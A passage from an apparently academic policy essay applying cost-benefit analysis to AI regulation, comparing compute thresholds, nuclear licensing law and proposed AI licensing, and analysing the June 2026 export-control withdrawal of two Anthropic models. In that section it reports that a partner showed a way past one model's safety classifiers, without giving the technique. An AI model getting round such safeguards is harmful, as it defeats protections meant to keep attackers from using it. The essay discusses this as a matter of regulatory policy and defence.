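Lighter duties also prevent less harm, so a low threshold isn't automatically right for them. Suppose each dangerous model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of damage, an expected harm of $100 million. Notification that prevents only 1 per cent of this harm averts $1 million, which is enough to justify the low threshold. A review that prevents half of it averts $50 million, which is too little. Even a delay that removed the danger would avert only $100 million, far less than the $1.5 billion needed. A crude screen is therefore easiest to justify when the duty costs little relative to the harm it prevents, while approval before release needs a much more accurate screen.

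A regulator can also use notification, which is cheap, to decide which models to review. Suppose all 40 developers notify the regulator, at a total cost of $2 million, and officials use the information to choose 15 models for review, including 7 of the 8 dangerous ones. The reviews cost $75 million, bringing the total to $77 million. This is $27 million more than the cost of reviewing every model above the high threshold, but it finds one more dangerous model. If finding that model averts $50 million of harm, the extra spending is worthwhile. Reviewing the other 25 models to find the eighth dangerous one would cost another $125 million, which is more than the harm it would avert.

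The scheme depends on notices that give officials useful information. A European notice must state the estimated computation and how the developer calculated it, which is a poor basis for choosing 15 models out of 40. Toner and Fist suggest a registry that would also record test results and safety practices. Collecting this information would cost more than $50,000 if the developer had not already run the tests, but large developers usually have.

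By this reasoning, the thresholds in the present laws seem reversed. Europe imposes more demanding duties at the lower threshold, while California and New York impose mostly publication and reporting duties at a threshold ten times higher. The European duties might still be efficient if they prevent much more harm, and the right to contest the presumption removes some of the unnecessary cost. But if tens of models are now above 10^25, many of them must be well behind the leaders, and there is a strong case for raising the threshold for full evaluations. The Commission could still require notification at 10^25. The American states could probably apply their cheap duties below 10^26, since the basic publication duty covers little more than a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

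The American duties may also achieve little. California's legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. For them, the law adds little cost and perhaps little safety, beyond making the reports more consistent and letting the state punish false ones. A $1 million fine is small for a company with $10 billion in revenue, which could owe up to $300 million in Europe. The law could be efficient because it costs so little, yet do little to prevent a catastrophe.

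A cost-benefit test would be hard to apply to any of these thresholds in advance. The regulator would need to know how many models are dangerous and how much harm a review prevents, which is largely what notification and testing are supposed to reveal. Requiring proof of net benefit first would keep the regulator from collecting that evidence. This is a good reason to exempt cheap reporting duties from a veto, but not expensive duties, because governments can begin with reports and use what they learn. California's Department of Technology must deliver its first review of the definitions by January 2027, and it could use that review to start recording what the threshold costs and which dangers it has revealed.

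## Licensing: permission before a reactor or an AI model is used

The AI laws in California and New York make large developers publish information about their models but let them release models without the government's permission, which a licensing law would require. American nuclear law has long required such permission for reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses them, must secure "adequate protection" of the public whatever the cost, but if it wants to make an existing plant safer than that, the benefits must justify the costs.

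### The floor and the cost test

Reactors run for decades, and engineers keep finding ways to improve them. The NRC often has to decide whether a plant it has already licensed must install something new, which it calls a backfit. Its 1970 rule let it require any backfit that gave "substantial, additional protection" and did not mention costs. The D.C. Circuit described two criticisms of this rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). The commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island complained that the rule had not made the NRC examine older plants systematically. The head of an NRC task force complained that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might sometimes have made plants less safe.

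In 1985 the NRC added a cost test. It would order a backfit only if the change substantially increased protection and the increase justified the costs, including the cost of shutting down the plant during the work. The rule exempted changes that a plant needed to avoid "undue risk", the NRC's other term for falling short of adequate protection. But the NRC also planned to apply the cost test whenever it reconsidered what counted as undue risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act never lets the NRC consider costs when deciding on backfits.

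The court did not fully agree with either side. One section of the Act requires adequate protection without mentioning costs, so the NRC must ignore costs when it decides what protection is adequate and when it enforces that level, "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty". Another section allows the NRC to demand more safety but does not require it to, and the NRC may weigh costs when it uses that power, even in a strict cost-benefit analysis. The court struck down the 1985 rule because it let costs influence decisions about adequate protection. The NRC issued a corrected version in 1988, and the same court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld it in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1989).

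Part of the reasoning is familiar from the cotton dust case: Congress knew how to ask for a comparison of costs and benefits and had not done so. The court also relied on a 1973 ruling in which the nuclear regulator of the day refused to weigh a plant's usefulness against its dangers, since a reactor is no safer because people need its electricity. (Judge Williams agreed with the outcome but declined to join this part of the opinion, because the two sides did not dispute it.)

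Suppose a new cooling pump would cost a plant $30 million and avert $20 million of expected harm. The NRC must order the pump if the plant would not be adequately safe without it, but may not order it if the plant is already adequately safe. An ordinary cost-benefit test would block the pump in both cases. For plants that are already adequately safe, the backfit rule is stricter than a cost-benefit test, because the gain in safety must also be substantial. A $10,000 valve that averts $50,000 of harm could fail because the improvement is too small.

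The NRC's floor also differs from OSHA's feasibility standard. OSHA looks for the most protective limit that an industry can survive. The NRC sets its floor without considering what the industry can afford, so a plant that cannot meet it could have to close. But the floor requires only adequate protection, which the court said would almost certainly not mean "zero risk", and a plant that meets it need not go further just because it could.

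### Who sets the floor

The NRC decides what protection is adequate largely case by case. In the 1989 case, the Union of Concerned Scientists asked for objective criteria to separate improvements needed for adequate protection from those that have to pass the cost test. The court refused because Congress had not defined adequate protection, the technology keeps changing, and the NRC could rely on its engineers' judgement. In most cases the agency checks only whether a plant complies with existing NRC rules, because it presumes that a compliant plant is adequately safe.

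This discretion lets officials consider costs that the safety floor is meant to exclude. An official who thinks the pump is too expensive can conclude that the plant is adequately safe without it, and one who wants the pump but cannot justify its cost can conclude that the floor requires it. A court that defers to engineering judgement will seldom notice that cost influenced either decision.

Deciding how much risk is acceptable without considering the benefits is also somewhat artificial. The 1987 opinion quotes the Supreme Court's remark in the benzene case that driving a car involves risk, yet few people consider it unsafe. But people tolerate the danger of driving largely because cars are useful. An honest regulator can still refuse to treat a particular plant's profits as a reason to lower its minimum safety standard. This is probably the rule's most valuable effect, because it gives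 people who live near a reactor the same protection Keating wanted for workers, so that their safety isn't traded for other people's lower electricity bills.

### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 changed

In *Executive Order 14300* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump accused the NRC of trying to insulate Americans from "the most remote risks" without proper regard for the costs. Of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978, only two had entered commercial operation. He ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations, including an 18-month deadline for deciding on any new reactor and stricter conditions on when the NRC can demand design changes after construction has begun. The NRC must also consider the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security when it issues licences. The order cites the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which requires licensing to be efficient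 and not to "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy.

This is hard to reconcile with the 1987 decision. If a reactor's economic benefits cannot lower the standard of adequate protection, the NRC can consider them only when setting requirements beyond that standard or deciding how to organise its reviews. A president cannot amend the Atomic Energy Act by executive order, and the order applies only so far as the law allows. But Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, so a court may eventually have to decide whether that act changed the meaning of adequate protection.

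The NRC has carried out much of the order. Its final rule *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) took effect in May. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing that the NRC proposed in July. Under the proposal, the NRC could no longer order changes to a certified design just to make reactors more alike, and plant owners could use calculations of accident probability to show that a modification needs no prior approval. In November the NRC limited its independent safety committee to safety-significant matters, such as first-of-a-kind designs, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

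None of this abolishes the minimum safety standard, and under the July proposal the NRC must still find "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection. But reviewers with a fixed deadline may have to judge adequacy on less evidence. The Union of Concerned Scientists is suspicious of the whole programme, and said in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the objective of the NRC's proposed security rule was simply to save owners money.

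A proposal on radiation goes furthest in removing safety requirements beyond a fixed limit. Plants must keep doses below numerical limits and also as low as is reasonably achievable. The NRC would delete the second requirement and keep the limits, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). NRC officials say the requirement has led to excessive caution at very low doses, and they would replace it with explicit thresholds for further controls. The change would save money without causing deaths if very low doses are harmless, but if they cause some cancers, plants may stop taking cheap precautions that would have passed a cost-benefit test.

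### Proposals to license AI models

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggested licensing as one way to control the most capable AI models. They argued for acting before release because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a widely available model, and models spread quickly. They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting, and a means of enforcement, such as requiring a licence to deploy a model and possibly another to develop it. A risk assessment would determine whether the developer released the model freely, released it with safeguards or did not release it. They warned against both overregulating and acting too slowly, and admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law.

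In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) call this kind of scheme approval regulation and describe three American precedents for it. Aviation officials approve an aircraft's design separately from its manufacture. Drug officials oversee a medicine from laboratory research through clinical trials and monitor it after it goes on sale. The NRC separates permission to build a reactor from permission to operate it. An AI regulator could similarly require permission to train a model, to offer access to it, or to publish its weights (the numbers adjusted in training, which let anyone who has them run the model).

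A regulator that grants permission in stages will come under pressure at the last one, since a company that has spent billions on training a model will badly want to release it. The Supreme Court considered this problem in a 1961 reactor case, in which unions argued that the regulator could hardly refuse an operating licence after a company had built the plant. The Court let construction go ahead on the understanding that the money spent would not count in favour of the licence. An AI regulator would likewise need to be firm in disregarding training costs when deciding whether to allow a model's release.

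In 2026, drug approval became the popular comparison for licensing AI models. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to the president, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". The article points out that a drug has a fixed formula that scientists can test, while a model's behaviour changes with further training, users' instructions and the systems it connects to. A regulator would have to approve every significant update or accept that people were using something it had not tested.

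Drug and nuclear licensing also differ in whether they count a product's benefits, and this difference matters more for costs. Drug regulators weigh a medicine's benefits against its harms, though only in terms of health, so they accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would never accept in a headache pill. The nuclear floor excludes the product's benefits. Someone who wants "an FDA for AI" and someone who wants "an NRC for AI" may therefore disagree about whether a very useful model should be allowed to be more dangerous.

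### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

On 2 June 2026 the president signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register. It requires officials to design a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, the developer of such a model would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and would help the government choose those partners. The order provides that the relevant section does not authorise a mandatory licence.

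Events soon made the word "voluntary" look doubtful. On 12 June the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. OpenAI added that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The government then lifted the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July.

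The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026).

Critics with quite different politics call the result licensing. The journalist Timothy B. Lee titled his article *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post by the Foundation for American Innovation, called the testing programme "involuntary" in practice. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, on an earlier White House request about Anthropic's model Mythos, an arrangement he called "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

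The description fits what the companies experienced, but this arrangement lacks some advantages of an ordinary licence. A reactor owner who objects to a backfit can read the standard and appeal the staff's decision. Outsiders do not know what an AI developer has to show under the framework, or whether it can appeal. The test questions should stay secret because developers could otherwise train models to pass, and enemies could learn what the government fears. Those reasons do not justify hiding the time limits, the grounds for refusal or the right of appeal.

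Nobody outside the government can check whether a secret framework's benefits exceed its costs. A legal duty to pass a cost-benefit test might not have helped, because such duties normally apply to formal rules, and an official can ask a company to wait without making a rule. A strict veto has the drawback that if Congress made formal rules much harder to adopt, officials would have more reason to rely on such requests.

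### Prior regulation or liability

A government could let companies release what they like and hold them liable for any harm. Steven Shavell argued in a 1984 article that the choice between liability and prior regulation depends on four conditions. Liability works better when companies know more than officials about the risks and possible precautions, because each company then chooses its own precautions. It also tends to be cheaper to run, because courts act only after someone is harmed. Prior regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it would probably escape a lawsuit, for example because victims could not trace the harm to its source. Shavell concluded that a full solution would use both.

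For AI, these conditions conflict. Developers know their models better than officials do, which favours liability, but no company could pay for a very large disaster. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets is about to release a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. A precaution costing $1 billion would halve that chance and avert $5 billion of expected harm, so it is well worth taking. But the company can lose only its $20 billion, so halving the risk saves it just $100 million on average. Liability alone gives it no financial reason to take the precaution.

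Joshua Gans is more favourable to liability. His *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024) models two competing technologies whose harms are unknown at the start. People learn about a harm by using the technology. If each technology starts with a 50 per cent chance of being harmful and spreads through half the economy without visible harm, its chance of being harmful falls to one in three.

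Suppose technology A turns out to cause harm of 15 and bring benefits of only 10, but an improved version would bring benefits of 20 with the same harm. A ban on using A prevents a loss of 5, but it also removes any reward for improving A, so society never gets the net gain of 5 from the better version. A tax of 15 on using A discourages use of the present version but leaves the improved one worth developing. Now suppose technology B has a one-in-three chance of causing harm of 15. Gans assumes that officials can tax only harms they know about, so B's users pay no tax. If the users were liable for the harm, they would pay 5 on average and would take the danger into account. He finds that liability does at least as well as the tax, the tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on use does better than a ban on research.

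The ranking depends on how large the harm is. In Gans's main case, harm exceeds the benefits of the early version but not those of the improved one. If harm exceeded both, nobody should use the technology, and he accepts that this strengthens the case for a ban. Liability also deters less when users cannot pay damages in full. If the early version of B brings benefits of 10 and its users can pay no more than that, their expected payment falls from 5 to 3.3.

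Gans does not model licensing, but a licence should do better than a ban because a developer who improves a rejected product can apply again. The value of a licence depends largely on whether officials can discover the harm before anyone uses the product. Gans considers learning from research in an extension of the model, and notes that it gives a reason for caution before adoption. Discovering harm through use is tolerable when a chatbot gives bad tax advice and its victims can claim compensation, but terrible when a model helps people make pathogens. A government could reasonably leave the tax advice to liability law and require a licence only where the damage would exceed what a developer could pay.

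### Approving too soon and delaying too long

A licensing agency can err by approving a dangerous product or by holding back a safe one. It has reason to fear the first mistake more, because people injured by an approved product can be identified and may be angry, while those who would have gained from earlier approval rarely know it. With AI, an agency also faces strong pressure to approve. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, warned after the GPT-5.6 delay that restricting access to the best models would undercut America's strategy in the AI race.

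An invented example compares the two mistakes. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, a dangerous model would cause $50 billion of harm if released, and each day of delay costs the company and its users $10 million. A 30-day review catches 80 per cent of dangerous models but holds back 5 per cent of safe ones for a further year. A 90-day review catches 95 per cent of dangerous models and holds back 2 per cent of safe ones for a further year. The figures are averages per model, in millions of dollars.

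| Length of review | Harm averted | Cost of the review period | Cost of holding back safe models | Net benefit | Net benefit if the harm would be $500 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 800 | 300 | 179 | 321 | 7,521 |
| 90 days | 950 | 900 | 72 | −22 | 8,528 |

If a dangerous model would do $50 billion of damage, the short review is efficient and the long one costs slightly more than it saves. The long review becomes the better choice once the damage exceeds about $164 billion. The administration faced a similar choice. An earlier draft of the June order allowed 90 days for review, according to Just Security, and the signed version allows 30. Judging which was right requires an estimate of the harm, which the order does not include.

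A staged release can reduce the harm done by the delay. While officials tested GPT-5.6, the vetted organisations could already use it, so society lost only part of the model's benefits. If a model has cyber capabilities, early access also lets defenders repair their software before attackers have the same tool. The risk is that a vetted organisation misuses the model or lets it leak.

### Licensing as a barrier to entry

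If an application costs $50 million in tests and paperwork, a company with 100 million users pays 50 cents per user, and one with a million users pays $50. The small company may never enter the market, and its absence lets the large one charge more. An analyst who counts only the cost of applications will miss both losses and underestimate the cost of licensing. Established companies may even welcome licensing because it can keep out competitors. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which is a reason to ask who would bear the costs, though it doesn't make the paper's arguments wrong.

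Licensing can also hold back designs that differ from those its rules were written for, as nuclear power shows. Gans recounts how the American navy chose light-water reactors, which use ordinary water, for its submarines, and how private companies then developed the same type for power stations, although heavy-water reactors had initially cost less to run and were probably safer. The NRC developed its rules around light-water plants. It now says that its framework can have "limited applicability" to other designs, according to Power Magazine, and its chairman calls the exemptions they need inefficient and unpredictable. Licensing criteria written for today's language models could likewise handicap a different and safer kind of AI. The NRC proposes to let applicants show by other methods that a design meets the same safety goal, and this remedy would suit AI as well.

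Choosing trusted partners also creates a barrier for customers. A bank or software company with early access to GPT-5.6 had a head start of about two weeks on competitors outside the group. That is a small advantage once, but it would matter more if officials favoured the same companies at every release.

A compute threshold can exempt small developers from licensing, and developers of the largest models spend so much on training that a $50 million application would hardly deter them. If a fixed threshold came to cover ordinary projects, licensing should be limited to fewer models, or the application should cost less for a developer whose model resembles one the agency has already approved.

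### Constitutional limits

An American licensing law must also satisfy the Constitution, even if its benefits far exceed its costs. Mark and Scher examine the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from speaking until an official allows it.

Mark and Scher discuss Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program as an academic project in the 1990s and needed a government licence to publish it abroad. A district court agreed that the requirement was a prior restraint on speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit declined to treat object code, which instructs a machine rather than a human reader, as protected expression. The case never reached the Supreme Court and is not binding. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Even if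 the First Amendment does protect a model, they expect courts to permit a licensing system for releases if it has proper procedural safeguards.

Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. As with the thresholds that moderate deontologists propose for surveillance, benefits that modestly exceeded the costs would not be enough. A restriction that the courts would strike down could still pass a cost-benefit test that put a price on lost speech.

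Mark and Scher see administrative law as the larger obstacle to licensing. Courts expect Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance, so an agency would need a new statute before it could license AI models. Rulemaking is also slow. Several generations of AI models would come out even within the 18 months that the NRC's new deadline allows for a reactor. An informal arrangement is faster, but an unpublished framework would have little of the clear congressional authority and fair procedure that a court may require.

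### What adequate protection would mean for an AI model

The June order sets a threshold for which models the government should examine, but no standard for which are safe enough to release. A cyber benchmark solves only part of the technical problem that made mandatory approval look unworkable. Just Security argues that it solves the problem, because a model either exploits a software flaw or does not. But a model that finds thousands of flaws could cause a wave of attacks or help defenders repair the flaws first, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge. A regulator would also have to measure how much the model adds to what attackers can already do, how well its safeguards resist attempts to defeat them, and how fast defenders can respond.

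It would then have to turn these measurements into a probability of serious harm. Suppose the floor required each model's yearly chance of catastrophe to be below 1 in 10,000. Experience could not establish this, because when nothing has gone wrong in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The regulator would need about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe, which would take 750 years with 40 models in use. The same formula applies to attacks that testers make on a model's safeguards. If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1 per cent, and at that rate criminals who tried a million times would succeed about 10,000 times.

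Nuclear engineers have the same shortage of accidents to learn from. They estimate how often individual parts fail and calculate how likely it is that enough of them fail together to damage the reactor core. This method suits AI less well, because software attackers adapt to obstacles and nobody has good failure rates for a model's ability to resist deception or stay under human control. An AI regulator could still ask developers for a reasoned case that several independent safeguards would all have to fail before a disaster. But any risk estimate based on that case would be far less reliable than a reactor's, and a floor that depended on it would leave officials as much discretion as the NRC has, with less engineering knowledge to guide them.

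The rule that benefits cannot lower the minimum safety standard would also need adjusting for AI models. People's need for power does not make a reactor safer, but a model that repairs hospital software does make the public safer. The regulator should count that protection, but not the developer's profits, when assessing whether release would raise or lower the total risk of serious harm. Executive Order 14300 makes a related point about reactors, noting that other energy sources also pollute and carry risks.

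Because no one can measure these things well, a floor for AI would have to be narrow at first. Congress could forbid the release of a model that testers have shown to give novices substantial help with mass-casualty attacks, unless its safeguards withstand independent attempts to break them. It could also require the agency to publish its reasons for each refusal. For lesser dangers, the agency could demand longer reviews or extra safeguards only if the benefits justified the delay.

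## The forced withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw two models it had released three days earlier. A licensing agency would have decided before the models reached the public. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, imposed the controls by letter, without estimating what they would cost or save.

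### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend software against attack. The safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers likely to help an attacker.

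Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before Anthropic could give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, including the company's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time allowed to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

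Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls and let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list of partners "at any time". He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal.

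### Two accounts of the danger

Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not explain in his letter to Anthropic why that risk made the restrictions necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

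David Sacks gave a fuller account, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). According to that account, a trusted partner of both sides (reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic) had shown a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, citing Axios, quotes an unnamed official who gave another reason: the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks.

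Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, complaining that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, which exposed minor, already known software flaws. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but blocks harmless requests more often.

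The dates, the two letters and the existence of a weakness are well documented, but much of the rest comes from interested parties. Anthropic ran the comparison with other models itself, and it also said that government testers found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Whether it refused to fix the weakness is disputed, as is how much time it had. A person close to the company told Reuters that the administration made contact on the Friday itself, which suggests Anthropic had hours rather than days. The same person said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick which tests he had relied on, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to remedy the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

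### The legal authority

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company by letter that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule usually needs.

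It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown points out that the department issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that put remote use of software outside export controls, and that a bill before Congress would grant the power Lutnick assumed he already had.

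The department could answer that access amounts to a transfer of the technology because foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Under export rules, giving a program's object code to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a determined engineer could reverse-engineer the source code from it. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority at least plausible because some of a model's answers, such as those that help with a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. That argument supports controlling dangerous answers much better than it supports banning all use by foreigners.

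Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the question. A short emergency order can thus escape review, leaving the government able to use the same power again.

### Whether the order reduced the danger

If Lutnick wanted to stop foreign intelligence services from using the two models through Anthropic, the order worked, because hardly anyone could use them. If he wanted to make cyberattacks less likely, it probably achieved little, because according to Anthropic's evidence an attacker who lost Fable 5 could get the same help from a weaker model. Officials could not be sure of this on 12 June, because a narrow weakness might have been the first sign of a general one that gave access to everything the model could do. Anthropic reports that nobody had found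 a general weakness by the end of the month.

The order also took a tool away from defenders. The reported weakness was in Fable 5's safeguards, but the order covered Mythos 5 too. The partners who used Mythos 5 already had the less restricted model, so the weakness gave no new reason to distrust them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, asking the government to lift the controls and assess AI risks openly in future.

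The most tangible gain from the order was the new classifier. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to act, the order pressured the company into building it. If he is wrong, Anthropic could have built it while people kept using the model.

### Narrower measures

When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. The government could have asked the company to send every request about software flaws to Opus 4.8 until it had repaired the weakness. Lawyers and biologists would have kept Fable 5, while attackers would have lost the capability that worried officials. This would have failed if the same trick also got past the broader filter, but a filter that blocks nearly everything on a subject is harder to get past.

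Officials could also have exempted the trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff on the first day instead of two weeks later. Rozenshtein warned that excluding foreign employees might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A few days' notice would have given the company time to build a nationality check, but would also have allowed a spy a few more days of access. Limiting the order to the countries named in the regulation would have spared most users, but spies can disguise where they are.

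Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the withdrawal on the lack of a standard process for evaluating such risks and of proportionate remedies. The president had ordered a classified testing process only ten days earlier, and the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that officials could not yet have put it into operation. Unless Anthropic really had rejected every lesser step, the withdrawal was probably not the cost-effective means.

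### What 19 days cost

No reliable figure exists for how much users lost. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but those people could still use Anthropic's other models or a competitor's. Their loss was the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model, plus the trouble of switching. This was probably small for most of them, but some businesses lost more. Legion claimed that every day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, according to TechSpot.

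For scale, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months after the models returned. That is about $3.5 billion every 19 days, but only part of it would have depended on the two models. Lost revenue also overstates the cost to society, because customers who switch to a competitor still spend their money there.

FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) estimated the effect on investors. Its central forecast of Anthropic's value soon after its stock market listing stayed near $1.1 trillion, but the pessimistic end of the range fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion after Lutnick lifted the controls. These figures are forecasts, not measured losses. Part of the remaining gap reflects the knowledge that the government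 can switch off a company's best product, and other AI developers may lose value for the same reason.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose the withdrawal costs $500 million and the feared misuse would cost $50 billion. The withdrawal is then worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of misuse by more than one percentage point. Both figures are invented, as are those in the table. The table also includes a narrower measure, which is to send all requests about software flaws to an older model.

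| Measure | Cost | Fall in probability of misuse | Net benefit | Net benefit if other models make the fall one-fifth as large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdraw both models | $500 million | 1.5 points | $250 million | −$350 million |
| Redirect requests about software flaws | $50 million | 1.2 points | $550 million | $70 million |

If attackers can find no substitute for Fable 5, the withdrawal passes a cost-benefit test, but the narrower measure is still more efficient. The withdrawal costs $450 million more and lowers the probability by only another 0.3 points, which is worth $150 million. If attackers can find substitutes, the withdrawal fails the test and the narrower measure still passes. Whether the withdrawal passes therefore depends on whether other models gave the same help, the fact that Anthropic and the government disputed most fiercely.

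### Secrecy, procedure and nationality

The calculation leaves out moral costs. Lutnick sent his letter confidentially, and the public could not read it until Bloomberg published it four days later. As with the unpublished testing framework, officials had good reason to keep the technical details secret, but not to withhold the standard they were applying or the conditions for lifting the order. Even Anthropic did not receive the details in writing, and a company cannot easily fix or contest a fault that officials will not describe.

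The 2018 Act provides for interagency consultation and public notice when the government identifies an emerging technology to control. The members of Congress asked whether the department had followed that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip those steps. Fair procedure mattered more than usual because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February the Department of Defense had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that designation unconstitutional, as the Brennan Center recounts. The defence secretary publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. The administration's allies deny that the order was retaliation, and these facts do not prove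 that it was. But without published reasons, people outside the government cannot tell whether the order was a security measure or a punishment.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. So the two sides agreed that the government should have this power but disagreed about how officials should use it.

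The order also divided people by nationality. It allowed American citizens and permanent residents to keep using Fable 5 but barred their colleagues on work visas. In practice everyone lost access, which hid the inequality until the government let a group of American organisations have Mythos 5 back first. Nationality is a poor proxy for working for a foreign intelligence service. Restricting access by nationality excludes billions of harmless people and misses a spy who uses an American's account. A government may owe more protection to its own residents, and it can prosecute them more easily, but neither is a strong reason to bar employees whom Anthropic already trusted with the model.

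In the more favourable case in the table, these moral costs would outweigh the withdrawal's net benefit if they were worth more than $250 million. Someone who regards fair procedure as a constraint would instead ask whether the emergency was serious enough to override it.

### Acting without a prior test

The argument for acting before doing a cost-benefit analysis is strongest when a mistaken restriction is easy to reverse and the harm it is meant to prevent is not. Anthropic could restore Fable 5 within a day, but nobody can undo an attack on a hospital. If officials spend a week on the analysis, the danger also continues during that week.

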